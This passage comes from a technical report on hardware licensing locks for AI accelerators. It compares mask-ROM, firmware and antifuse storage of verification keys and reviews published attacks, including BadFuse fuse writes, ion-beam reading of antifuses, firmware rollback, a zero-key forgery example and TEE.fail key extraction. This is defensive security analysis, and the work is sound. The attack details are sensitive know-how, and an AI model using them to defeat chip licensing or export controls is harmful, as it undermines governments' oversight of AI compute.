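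(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose that 10,000 chips in a run of a million have the wrong key, so *p* is 1%. That would be enough chips for the scale of misuse that concerns Petrie. An inspector would need to examine 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one with the wrong key. Examination destroys the chips, which at $30,000 each would be worth about $9 million in total. If a tenth of the run had the wrong key, examining 29 chips would be enough.

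These figures assume that inspectors choose the chips themselves from the entire run. A manufacturer that selected the samples could hand over only good ones, and inspectors could never sample chips from a secret run. Because imaging destroys each chip, inspectors cannot check the ones that will be used, so even a fair sample leaves some uncertainty about them.

Even if inspectors find the right key on a chip, the chip may also contain a second key or a circuit that ignores the result of the signature check. To look for these, inspectors would have to image the rest of the block, reconstruct its circuits and compare them with the approved design, which is far more work than reading an array. Petrie suggests that giving the blocks several different physical layouts may be worthwhile, but inspectors would then have to reconstruct each layout separately. Imaging a chip cannot show whether somebody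 has copied the authorizer's signing key.

### One key for each set of masks

With small chips, a single set of masks can print more than one key, because one mask can hold several dies and each could have a different constant. A mask has room for only one large accelerator die. Taalas's chip measures 815 square millimeters, which The Next Platform describes as close to the largest area a mask can print, and the H100 measures 814.

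Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen signing key could unlock only one batch. With hardwired keys, each batch would need its own version of at least one mask. If ten upper-layer masks cost the estimated $2.3 million, a separate key for every 10,000 chips would add $230 per chip, under 1% of an H100's price. If the key fit on a single upper layer, it would add about $23 per chip.

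A million chips would then need 100 versions of those masks. The factory would have to keep the versions separate, the authorizer would have to know which key each chip used, and inspectors would have to sample every batch. With much smaller batches, the masks become expensive per chip. At $2.3 million per batch, a separate key for every 100 chips would add $23,000 to the cost of each chip.

Small production runs have the same problem whatever the masks contain. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, a discussion among lithography experts, one panelist says mask prices matter less for leading-edge computing chips than for low-margin products. Another gives the example of the B-2 bomber, of which there are only 19. Upgrading the whole fleet would take just 19 chips plus replacements, so even a military customer would notice the cost of the masks.

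Makers of general-purpose chips have a different reason for rarely hardwiring keys: they do not know who will use the chips. A microcontroller company may sell the same part to thousands of customers, who each need to sign their own software. Zonenberg and colleagues say that storing keys in mask ROM is therefore limited to game consoles and other specialized products for which only the chip's manufacturer may sign the software.

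Licensed accelerators could resemble consoles in this respect, as long as one authorizer covered the whole production run. If several governments each wanted exclusive control of the chips sold in their territory, the manufacturer would need a different mask for each government and would have to decide in advance how many chips to make with each mask.

The authorizer also has to create its keys before the factory makes the masks. SemiAnalysis estimates that Intel began preparing masks for its Ice Lake server chip in early 2018, and the chip went on sale in April 2021. Nvidia often needs less than a year for the same stages. Storing the key in one of the last wiring layers would let the authorizer choose it later, perhaps two months before delivery if production moved as fast as Taalas's. But a government that joined the scheme after that point could not add its key to chips already made.

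## Verification keys written after manufacture: firmware and antifuses

If the verification key is part of the firmware, a chip maker can send a new key to chips it sold years ago. In Petrie's 2024 licensing scheme, the regulator's public key is a constant inside the firmware file, and the chip maker signs the whole file with its own private key. Each time the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the maker's signature before letting the firmware run, a process called secure boot.

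The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for an unused license. It accepts one only if the license is for that chip, has a higher ID number than any the chip has used, grants a reasonable amount of work (not a negative number, for instance) and has a signature that matches the regulator's key. Petrie estimated that a working prototype would take about three months and a sturdier version about six. The firmware would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

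### A lock that depends on the chip maker

The chip accepts the regulator's key only because the maker signed the file that contains it. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore replace that key or remove the license check. According to Petrie, a thief could steal the maker's signing key, or someone could get an employee to put a backdoor in the firmware. Petrie also argues that chip makers should probably not decide who gets licenses, because they have conflicts of interest, but under this scheme a maker could openly change who decides by signing an update.

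Computer makers have already lost control of a key this important. A PC's secure boot depends on its platform key, and in December 2022 someone working for several US device manufacturers put one of these keys, including its private part, in a public GitHub repository. According to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024), the leak undermined secure boot on more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, and the security firm Binarly revealed it only in July 2024. Candid.Technology's *Secure Boot isn’t secure on hundreds of devices from top manufacturers* reports that hundreds of models also shipped with a test key from the firmware supplier American Megatrends International, which had probably labeled the key as unfit for use in products.

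Those keys could be replaced because they were in firmware. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, told owners to install updated firmware. That works for owners who want the lock to hold, but a smuggler would prefer to skip the update and keep the bad key.

Owners may also be able to avoid licensing by running old firmware. A version that the maker signed before licensing existed still has a genuine signature, so secure boot alone would let it run. The usual defense is a ratchet, a minimum version number that the chip stores in fuses and can only raise. If licensing first appears in version 8, a chip with its ratchet at 8 refuses anything older, but a chip still at 7 will run version 7 without a license. Similarly, if version 9 has a flaw that lets owners skip the license check, they can keep using version 9 after version 10 fixes the flaw, unless the ratchet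 has moved to 10.

The maker can set the ratchet on new chips at the factory. On chips it has already sold, the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases, and requiring an attestation from each chip, a signed statement about its own software, to prove that the ratchet has moved. Someone who bought smuggled chips has no reason to install the update, because they have no warranty to lose.

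### What public documents show about the H100

Petrie concluded from a product brief that the H100 already had the necessary features. In the brief, Nvidia describes a component called the CEC, which checks the firmware before the accelerator starts and provides rollback protection and key revocation.

Later documents mostly support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe on-die hardware that checks a key fused into each chip and allows only firmware signed by Nvidia. (The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation.) They list software rollback among the attacks that the chips' confidential-computing mode should withstand, but exclude sophisticated physical attacks. For that mode, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists going back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". This could mean that the hardware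 would refuse the older version or only that Nvidia advises against it.

The CEC is a separate chip, and during a shortage Nvidia offered versions of the A100 and five other accelerators without it. According to Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, these boards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. A regulator could have required licensing firmware on them, but could not have confirmed remotely that the owner had installed it.

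The chip also has to record which licenses it has used, and the space available for this is unknown. Petrie guessed that there might be only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. With 100 bits and one bit per license, weekly licenses would last less than two years. For a five-year life, each license would have to cover about 18 days, so the authorizer could not stop the chip as quickly. If the chip had no suitable memory, it could request a new license at each start and include random data in the request, which is close to the method of the 2025 design.

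### Writing a key into antifuses

With antifuses, the security block can read the verification key directly from permanent memory, and the maker's firmware key no longer matters. Zonenberg and colleagues explain that such memory is popular because it works with ordinary manufacturing processes and needs no extra masks. The manufacturer writes the key after the chip is finished, typically in four steps:

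1. **Program.** Apply a high voltage to every antifuse that should hold a 1. The rest stay at 0.
2. **Verify.** Read the bits back and compare them with the authorizer's published key. Then test whether the chip accepts genuine licenses and rejects forged ones.
3. **Lock.** Program another bit that disables further writing to the key.
4. **Enable enforcement.** Program a bit that makes the chip refuse to work without a valid license.

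The chip has a separate enforcement bit because the factory has to run it before it has a key. Hardwiring the key would not automatically remove this problem, because the factory would still need to test finished chips, either with genuine licenses from the authorizer or in a test mode that someone must later switch off.

Petrie's architecture makes antifuse keys more expensive than on an ordinary chip. If each of 10,000 blocks had its own 512-bit copy, the chip would need 5.12 million antifuses for keys alone. About half would hold a 1 and need writing. If one write in ten million failed, nearly a quarter of chips would have at least one block that rejected genuine licenses, and one such block can spoil the chip's results.

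Storing a 256-bit hash of the key would halve the number of antifuses. The full key would then arrive with each license, and the block would hash it and compare the result with the stored value. Many chips, including the AMD and Nvidia products described below, already store a hash. The designers could also store one copy for the whole chip, but the blocks would no longer be independent.

### Blank keys, test keys and unset bits

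An unwritten antifuse key reads as all zeros, which could cause a badly designed checker to accept forged licenses. Some circuits use the coordinates (0, 0) to represent the point at infinity. In these circuits, if the verification key *Q* is all zeros, *u*₂*Q* is also the point at infinity, and the signature check depends only on the public point *G*.

On the small curve used earlier, a forger could submit the signature (9, 2) for a license that hashes to *e* = 10. The block would compute *w* = 2<sup>−1</sup> = 10 and *u*₁ = 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 19. If *Q* is zero, the result is 5*G* = (9, 16). Its *x*-coordinate matches the first number in the signature, so the block would accept a license that the authorizer never signed. Checking that the key satisfies the curve's equation prevents this, since 0² does not equal 0³ + 2 × 0 + 2. Each chip with a programmable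 key has to make this check itself.

Test keys cause the same problem in antifuses as in firmware, except that an update cannot replace them. In *Secure Boot on IMX*, a guide to NXP chips, the software company Foundries.io supplies sample development keys and the matching fuse values, and warns that the fuses cannot be changed after programming. A manufacturer that wrote those sample values into a product would let anyone with the sample private keys sign code for it.

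By contrast, the guide to the same family of chips from U-Boot, a widely used open-source startup program, warns that an error in the key hash produces a chip that does not boot. The error can rarely be corrected because fuse bits can change only from 0 to 1. Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, written for its small Jetson computer modules, gives the example of a fuse that holds 1 (001 in binary). It can become 3 (011) or 5 (101) but never 4 (100), because the last bit cannot return to 0.

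Reading the fuses back catches many of these mistakes. In *Fuse Burning Failure on Jetson Orin Nano JP6.2.2 (r36.5)*, a developer reported that the programming tool had written the key hash but not two of the security settings. In *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, another developer found that the final SecurityMode fuse still read 0, although the programming log listed it as already having the requested value. These are individual support requests, so they can't be used to estimate how often provisioning fails.

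A lack of errors can also be misleading. In *i.MX Security Reference Design Clarification Questions*, a developer working with an NXP chip asked why it reported no authentication problems when its key fuses read as zeros. According to the guide in U-Boot, these chips refuse software without the right signature only after a separate last step, which NXP calls closing the device. Testing with only genuine software, or only genuine licenses, doesn't show whether the device has been closed.

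A different risk is that enabling enforcement too early could make the board unusable. In *Jetson Orin Nano 8GB no output after burning SecurityMode fuse*, a developer set the final fuse while the key hash still read as zeros, and the board stopped responding. It is unclear whether the missing key was the cause.

### PC makers that left AMD's fuses unset

Large manufacturers also skip these steps. AMD's Platform Secure Boot lets a computer maker fuse the hash of its public key into an AMD processor, which then checks the first part of the startup firmware against that key. AMD ships the processors with the feature off.

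For *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), the security firm IOActive read the fuse settings on a range of computers and found that almost none had Platform Secure Boot enabled. The fuses on a Lenovo IdeaPad 1 Gen7 were unprogrammed. IOActive had already reported improperly configured fuses on an Acer Swift 3 in *Back to the Future with Platform Security* (2023). The firmware also lacked the signing key and signature, which suggests that the makers had disabled the feature when they built the firmware. If a maker includes the feature in its firmware, the processor programs its own fuses the first time the computer starts.

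The makers' replies suggest they had considered the feature and decided against it. Acer told IOActive that the feature was optional on consumer products and that its absence from the Swift 3 was not a vulnerability. Lenovo had made it standard on consumer laptops in 2022, but said turning it on in older machines might frustrate customers if something went wrong. Huawei had no plans to change its early AMD product and asked IOActive not to publish the finding.

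Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that most motherboard makers also leave the feature off. Turning it on ties the processor to one manufacturer's boards, a drawback for companies that sell boards separately. Makers of licensed accelerators would have a similar reason to leave enforcement off, since customers would pay more for a chip that never locks. A regulator that relied on an enforcement bit would have to check it on every chip.

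The order of the last two steps also matters. AMD uses one fuse to enable the check and another to lock the settings. IOActive points out that if someone sets the lock while the enabling fuse is still 0, the check stays off permanently. An attacker could do this to a computer whose maker had left the fuses blank.

A correct key does not protect firmware that the check leaves out. A Lenovo ThinkPad P16s Gen1 had Platform Secure Boot enabled, but a later stage of Lenovo's own checking skipped part of the firmware. IOActive replaced a component in that part with a malicious one, and the computer loaded it. Lenovo then issued updates for the affected models.

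### BadFuse and the missing write lock

Shen and Qin examined AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, code-named Milan. Each contains a small secure processor that starts the machine and signs attestations with keys derived from a root secret in the chip's fuses. Once the permanent startup code has loaded the secret, a hardware latch blocks further reads until the machine loses power. But Shen and Qin found that firmware on the secure processor could still write to the fuses.

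They used this gap in two attacks, which they call BadFuse. In the first, they added the hash of their own public key. The chip then accepted firmware they had signed, and that firmware obtained the root secret. In the second, they recovered the secret indirectly, from the effects of additional fuse writes. AMD had designed two error checks for these fuses that would have made the second attack much harder, but had left the checks disabled.

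Both attacks work through software alone, but they first require running unauthorized code on the secure processor. Shen and Qin did this through a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. In April 2026, AMD's expert replied that he or she saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on an earlier attack that exploits a known flaw. AMD added in a security brief, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 2026), that it had fixed the flaw for EPYC in 2021 and that the earlier attack does not work on newer firmware.

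The reply is weaker if the attacker controls the machine. The permanent startup code on these processors has no rollback protection, so anyone who can rewrite the firmware memory, possibly including the owner of a licensed accelerator, can restore a vulnerable version.

Shen and Qin ran their experiments on one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, so their results do not show that any accelerator has the same gap. A block that stores only a public key has no equivalent of the root secret, but the first attack would apply directly to it. An owner who could add a verification key could sign licenses for that chip indefinitely. Shen and Qin recommend write protection built into the fuse hardware, mandatory error checks and, on these processors, no support for custom root keys.

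### Settings misread at power-on

Correctly written antifuses protect a chip only if the chip reads them correctly. Many chips copy their permanent settings into temporary registers just after power-on, and an error during this copy can turn a protection off until the next restart.

The RP2350, a microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, keeps its security settings in antifuses and loads them early in reset. As a safeguard, the loading circuit first reads a section with a known value. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes how an entrant in a public hacking contest still defeated the settings by disturbing the chip's voltage. heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350* reports that Raspberry Pi added the contest's findings to the chip's list of known errors and planned to fix some in later revisions.

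One remedy is to keep checking after startup. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, software can set OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory to recheck its contents periodically. A block could also treat any invalid reading as a missing key and stop working, so that a disturbance would stop the chip instead of unlocking it.

### OpenTitan's move to programmable keys

Despite these risks, OpenTitan moved its keys from mask ROM to one-time-programmable memory. The earlier design held up to eight keys in ROM, and a manufacturer could invalidate a key but could not add one without new masks. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes the later design, in which the manufacturer writes the keys into each chip in the factory. OpenTitan says it made the change so that the manufacturer can change keys between production runs and give different products different keys, including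 keys that belong to a customer who wants full control over the startup software.

The new arrangement takes up little space on a chip that needs only one set of keys. Four elliptic-curve keys at 68 bytes each, four keys for a second signature method at 40 bytes each and a 32-byte hash of all eight come to 464 bytes. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* now lists slots for a different second method, ML-DSA, which should withstand quantum computers.

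As in the ROM design, test keys stop working once a chip enters its production state. At least one valid key must also be present before the factory enables the permanent startup code, so a blank chip should not reach that step.

Both of OpenTitan's reasons would apply to licensed accelerators. Antifuse keys could differ from chip to chip without new masks, which each batch of hardwired keys would need. The manufacturer could also wait until shortly before shipment to decide which government's key to write. Because the key is public, every chip could report it electronically for inspection, although inspectors would have to trust the reporting circuit.

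A company that writes its own key into an OpenTitan chip wants the check to work, but an accelerator maker would be writing a regulator's key into chips that some buyers would prefer unlocked. Those buyers would gain from a mistake. Petrie's preference for mask ROM makes more sense if the authorizer does not fully trust the people who provision the chips.

### Detecting added ones

OpenTitan locks the key memory in the factory. According to the project, the lock is necessary even after the factory has written every key, because an attacker who could still write to the memory might turn more 0s into 1s and weaken a key. Each stored value has an integrity code, a few extra bits that the chip uses to detect errors, but the attacker might find a change to the value whose new code can also be written by only turning 0s into 1s.

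An attacker can defeat a single parity bit, the simplest integrity code, by changing two 0s to 1s. The parity bit records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For example, the 8-bit value 10110010 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If an attacker changes the value to 10111110, it has six 1s, so the parity bit is still correct and the change goes undetected.

Storing the complement of each bit exposes every such change. The complement has a 1 wherever the value has a 0, and the reverse:

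| | Value | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| As the factory wrote it | 10110010 | 01001101 |
| After an attacker adds a 1 at the end | 10110011 | 01001101 |
| What a valid pair would need | 10110011 | 01001100 |

To make the pair valid again, the attacker would have to change the last bit of the complement back to 0, which an antifuse does not allow. A correctly written bit and its complement contain exactly one 1. If both are 1, someone has added a 1. If both are 0, the factory never wrote that bit, so the check also catches blank and half-written keys.

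This method doubles the number of antifuses, from 512 to 1,024 for one key. A more compact code stores the number of 0s in the value as a binary number. The example has four 0s, so the code is 0100. Changing one of them to a 1 leaves three 0s, so the code would have to become 0011. But the attacker can only turn 0s into 1s, which makes a binary number larger, so they cannot lower the code to match. A 512-bit key would need ten extra bits.

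OpenTitan instead has the startup code compare a hash of all the keys with a stored 256-bit hash. An attacker who changed the keys could turn 0s in the stored hash into 1s to match the new hash, but only if the new hash had a 1 everywhere the stored one already did. About half of the stored bits are 1, so the chance of this is about 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. A key altered by adding 1s would also rarely satisfy the elliptic-curve equation.

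None of these checks would stop an attacker from writing a complete, valid key into an empty slot, so the manufacturer has to lock unused slots as well as full ones. The checks also do nothing if they are off, as they are on Milan. Even when a check correctly detects tampering, the chip may have to stop working permanently, so anyone with write access could destroy an honest owner's chip by triggering the check. This is another reason to lock the slots.

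### Comparing the three storage methods

Firmware would be the easiest option to manage for an authorizer that expects to change keys often or add new governments, but it would also be the easiest to lose control of. Antifuses suit a manufacturer that the authorizer can supervise closely, because most provisioning errors are visible on each finished chip. Mask ROM is less flexible but requires the least trust after fabrication.

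| Storage | Who can change the key | When | Likely error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The chip maker, or anyone who obtains its firmware-signing key | At any time, through a signed update | A leaked or test key, or an owner who runs older firmware | Issue corrected firmware and raise the ratchet, in the factory where possible |
| Antifuse | The factory that provisions the chip, or anyone who can still write to it if the lock is missing | After fabrication, normally once | A blank, mistyped or test key, or an unset lock or enforcement bit | Read back every chip, test it with genuine and forged licenses, and lock all slots |
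| Mask ROM | The chip's designers, their suppliers or the mask maker | Before fabrication, or with new masks for later chips | A wrong or extra key on every chip from the same masks | Test the design with a genuine license, audit the layout and sample finished chips |

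## Secrets on the chip: how they are extracted and what their absence protects

A chip that checked licenses with a secret key would have to keep that key hidden, but a public verification key does not need to be hidden. The more chips share a secret key, the more an attacker would gain by reading it.

### What a copied key is worth

If every chip in a production run held the same secret key, an attacker could buy one accelerator for about $30,000, destroy it to read the key, and make licenses for the whole run. Thousands of security blocks would add no protection, because one key would satisfy all of them.

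If every block had its own key, an attacker who stole one could make licenses for only that block. To unlock 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the attacker might need up to 100 million keys, and would have to extract them without damaging the chips, because keys from a destroyed chip would not unlock any other.

A public verification key is useless to a thief unless someone finds a way to calculate the signing key from it. Once calculated, the signing key would unlock every chip with that verification key, just as a stolen shared secret would unlock every chip that holds it.

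### Imaging, probing and side channels

Imaging shows the physical state of a memory, and the equipment needed depends on how the memory stores a bit. Zonenberg and colleagues note that an ordinary optical microscope can read the oldest laser-cut fuses, while metal fuses generally require an electron microscope. Writing a modern antifuse ruptures an insulating layer that may be only a nanometer thick, too thin for a scanning electron microscope to show. Imaging destroys the chip but does not require it to be running.

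Probing uses a microscopic needle to measure an electrical property at one point, such as the resistance of a single memory cell. With precise enough needles it always works, because a memory has to produce some electrical difference between a 0 and a 1. But it reads only one bit at a time.

Side-channel measurement records signals such as a chip's power consumption or radio emissions while it uses a secret. These signals vary slightly with the data being processed. An attacker can try different guesses for part of a key, predict the signal each would produce, and see which prediction best fits the recordings. The differences are so small that an attack may need hundreds of thousands or millions of recordings, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026).

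Side-channel measurement leaves the chip intact, so it is the main threat to a design with a different key in every block. A simple defense is to make each block wait between attempts. At one attempt per second, making a million recordings of one block would take 11.6 days, and measuring 10,000 blocks in turn would take 317 years. An attacker could measure several blocks at once, but their signals would overlap.

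Designers can also disguise the signals. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi offered $20,000 for a practical side-channel attack on its protected version of AES, a standard shared-key cipher. Nearly six months later nobody had won, so the company made the task easier by removing one of the protections, the random ordering of operations. In its own tests, the company could tell a key of all zeros from a key of all ones but could not narrow down a real key. The lack of a winner is only weak evidence of security, since unlocking thousands of accelerators would be worth far more than $20,000.

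### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

For years, vendors sold antifuses as memory that attackers could not read. Zonenberg and colleagues quote one vendor's claim that an antifuse's state is "virtually impossible to detect". They also know of a security-testing firm that assumed attackers could read flash memory, ROM and electronic fuses, but not antifuses. An attacker could cut out a cell and examine it in a transmission electron microscope, but a commercial laboratory quoted slightly over $3,000 per sample. Zonenberg and colleagues estimate that reading a 256-bit key at that price would cost more than half a million dollars.

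Their 2025 study found a much faster method. They tested it on Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar and has 40-nanometer circuits. They used a focused ion beam, which scans a surface with charged atoms. Electrical contacts to written antifuses let the charge drain away and look bright, while contacts to blank ones hold it and look dark. One image shows many cells, with enough contrast for software to read them.

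The team first took about three days and used two practice chips to locate each address in the memory. After that, an attack required only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours with a focused ion beam. Reading a section of 4,096 cells took about an hour. A focused ion beam costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but the University of Washington rents one to companies for $200 an hour, plus $165 an hour for staff assistance, so five hours with assistance would cost about $1,800. The team's employer, IOActive (2025), expects a real attacker to buy several target chips in case one is damaged.

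The half-million-dollar estimate somewhat overstates the improvement because, for a short key at a known location, probing was already far cheaper than cutting out every cell. The ion beam makes it practical to read the whole memory, so an attacker no longer has to know where the key is.

The method has one important limit. The cells share contacts in pairs, so an image shows the OR of two rows: a 1 if either cell holds a 1, and a 0 only if both hold 0. How much of a key this reveals depends on what is in the other row:

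| Key | Other row | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | 00000000 (blank) | 10110010 |
| 10110010 | 01100011 (another key) | 11110011 |
| 10110010 | 01001101 (complement of the key) | 11111111 |

Zonenberg and colleagues think many products leave the other row blank because the RP2350 sets access permissions for a whole page of memory at a time and a page may contain only one key. An attacker could then read the entire key from the image. If the other row held an unrelated random key, a 256-bit key would still have about 176 bits of uncertainty, far too many to guess. Storing the key's complement in the other row hides the key completely from this version of the attack and also exposes tampering. But the team is working on ways to read the two rows separately, which would probably defeat that protection.

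The team had entered the attack in Raspberry Pi's hacking contest, and the company paid the full $20,000 prize for each winning entry, according to *Raspberry Pi Announces the Winners of Its RP2350 Capture the Flag Contest*. A revised chip in mid-2025 fixed several other flaws that contestants had found, but not this one. Raspberry Pi said in *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* that the team had read the memory "painstakingly, and at significant expense". The company accepted that an extended attack might recover everything, and promised guidance on storing secrets to withstand one.

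The expense of extraction may well deter someone who wants to copy the software in a cheap gadget, but it would not deter someone who could use one shared key to unlock a million accelerators. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to assume that an attacker can read any memory on a chip, and to use either a different key for each device or public-key cryptography, so that the chip holds no valuable long-term secret.

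### What is known about 4-nanometer chips

The experiment does not show that anyone can read antifuses on a current accelerator. Accelerators have far smaller features than the RP2350, and their transistors have a different shape, with current flowing through a thin fin that stands up from the surface. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the same physics to apply to many manufacturers and generations of chips, but they tested only one kind of memory at 40 nanometers.

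Published research on newer chips is scarce. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two decades of work on reconstructing circuits from finished chips. Most of the studies that reported a chip generation used chips between 180 and 28 nanometers. Only four examined chips with fin-shaped transistors, and none examined the next generation. The survey is indirect evidence about extracting secrets, because reconstructing a circuit is a different task from reading a memory.

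The lack of publications is also weak evidence about what governments can do. The equipment can cost millions of dollars, and Karadağ and colleagues say its practical use is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work. Antifuses also seemed safe until someone tested them. A designer should therefore assume that a government could read a secret from a 4-nanometer chip. It is much less certain that a smuggling network could. The lack of published work also makes it harder for independent inspectors to check that an accelerator contains the approved circuits.

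### Keys extracted from Intel servers

An attacker may not need to open the chip if the secret also passes through other hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. Servers use these keys to prove that a program is running in a protected environment, where even the machine's owner should not be able to read its data. The team built its recording equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

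With an extracted key, researchers could forge proof that any program was running in a protected environment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU programs without protection, by presenting another computer's evidence as their own. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent, and Intel said it could not change the memory encryption on current processors through an update.

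The team did not read secrets stored in fuses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where equipment outside the processor can intercept them. Software can also expose a secret that is difficult to image, as Shen and Qin showed with BadFuse.

An attestation key is a much better target for theft than a license key for one security block. The attestation key identifies a machine that others trust, so a thief can use it on a different machine, even after destroying the original. The license key would be useful only with its own block.

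The attack also shows why checking a signature is safer than making one. During signing, Intel's software multiplied a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, and the memory traffic revealed that number. To check a signature, a security block also multiplies points, but by *u*₁ and *u*₂, which anyone can calculate from the license and its signature. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys on AMD servers from software that takes the same time whatever the key is. Petrie recommends such constant-time methods for blocks that hold secrets, but these methods hide only differences in timing.

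### Toll units and their brief secret

A commenter in the online discussion *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* proposed a similar design without signatures. "Toll units" in dozens to thousands of places on a GPU would block its signals unless the owner had paid for more computing. Each unit would generate a random 128-bit challenge, encrypt it with a public key and send the result to Nvidia, which would hold the private key needed to decrypt it. When the unit received the original challenge back, it would add perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations to its allowance.

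As in Petrie's main design, the chip permanently stores only a public key. But while a toll unit waits for a reply, it holds the correct answer, which is the challenge itself. An attacker who read the challenge from the unit could return it without contacting Nvidia.

The comment does not specify an encryption method, but a simple one works on the small curve used earlier, with the private key *d* = 7 and the public key *Q* = (0, 6). Suppose the unit's challenge is 11 and it picks another random number, 3. It computes two points:

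3*G* = (10, 6)

3*Q* = (6, 3)

The unit disguises the challenge by XORing it with the *x*-coordinate of the second point, which gives 11 XOR 6 = 13. It sends Nvidia the point (10, 6) and the number 13. Nvidia multiplies the point by its private key and also gets (6, 3), because 7 × 3*G* is the same as 3 × 7*G*. It then computes 13 XOR 6 = 11 to recover the challenge. An attacker who learned either 3 or 11 from the unit could recover the challenge without the private key.

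Each challenge works only once, in one unit, so stealing it is worth much less than stealing a permanent key. To keep a chip running, an attacker would have to read a new challenge from nearly every unit at each renewal. A predictable random number generator would be more serious, because the attacker could work out the answers without measuring anything.

Petrie's nonces avoid this problem because knowing a nonce does not help anyone sign it. A signed license can also specify how much work it allows, whereas a returned challenge shows only that someone knew the answer.

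### Symmetric keys as insurance

Petrie still proposes putting secrets in some blocks, in case someone breaks the public-key method. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break a 256-bit elliptic curve with 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units built from many physical qubits. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), the attack would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, while the largest current machines it lists have around 1,000 to 1,200.

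No existing quantum computer can carry out the attack, but the estimated number of operations it needs has fallen quickly. The estimate was about 230 billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive quantum operation, in 2017 and is 70 to 90 million in 2026. A verification key in mask ROM has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. Some public-key methods should resist quantum computers, but Petrie notes that experts are still reviewing them.

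In the symmetric-key version, each block stores a 256-bit secret in antifuses, and the authorizer has a copy. The block sends a random nonce, and the authorizer computes a tag for it with AES-256. As with the mix of random nonces and counters, an attacker would have to defeat both the symmetric-key and the public-key blocks, so adding secrets in this way does not weaken the public-key blocks.

The insurance works only if every symmetric block has a different key. The authorizer also has to protect its copies of the keys. If each of a million chips had 1,000 symmetric blocks, the keys would take up 32 gigabytes, which a thief could carry away on a memory stick. The factory also needs the keys, at least while it writes them into the chips.

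Petrie's estimate of the size of these blocks appears to be too low. The paper gives 20 square micrometers for an AES circuit with side-channel protection at 40 nanometers. But an exceptionally compact AES circuit from Lan, of Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics, takes up 1,800 square micrometers, also at 40 nanometers, which is 90 times as much. *Domain-Oriented Masking* (2016) reports about 6,000 gates for a protected AES design.

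Petrie's conclusion that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit in less than 1% of an accelerator still holds. At four transistors per gate, 30,000 circuits of 6,000 gates would have 720 million transistors, or 0.9% of an H100's total. Each block's memory and other parts would add to this.

### A block without cryptography

Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptographic algorithm, in case the algorithms or the circuits that run them are flawed. The block stores 10,000 secret random bits in antifuses, and the authorizer has a copy. For each license, the block's nonce selects 50 positions, and the authorizer must return the bits in those positions. A physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences, could replace the antifuses.

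The owner can record every license, so the secret gradually leaks. Petrie therefore suggests monthly licenses and allows for about 100 in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. A new request would then include an average of 25 bits the owner had not seen. Trying all 2<sup>25</sup> combinations at one per second would take about a year.

This estimate is too optimistic because some nonces are much easier to answer than others. If the owner knows half the bits, about one nonce in 2,100 requires 13 or fewer unknown bits. If the block issued a new nonce every second on request, the owner would find an easy one in about 36 minutes, on average. Trying all 8,192 (2<sup>13</sup>) combinations would then take less than two and a half hours.

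The block could prevent this by choosing a new nonce after every wrong answer. For each requested bit, the owner would then either know the answer or have an even chance of guessing it. The chance of getting all 50 right would be

(3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million

At one try per second, the owner would take about three weeks on average to find a correct answer. With a larger secret of 20,000 stored bits, and 100 bits in each license, the owner would need about three trillion tries, or nearly 100,000 years at the same rate.

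Even the original version could slow down an attacker who had broken every other block, because the owner would have to guess a separate answer for each one. But that version would need 10,000 antifuses per block, and the authorizer would have to store every bit.

### Whether the main design resists scanning and side channels

Petrie writes that the main design is "not susceptible to scanning or sidechannel attacks" because the chip stores no secrets. This is correct for license forgery. Checking a signature uses no secret number, so even a perfect record of the block's computations would not help the owner sign another license.

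The claim applies only to the public-key blocks. If the same chip has symmetric-key blocks or a private key for attestation, it still has secrets that an attacker could extract.

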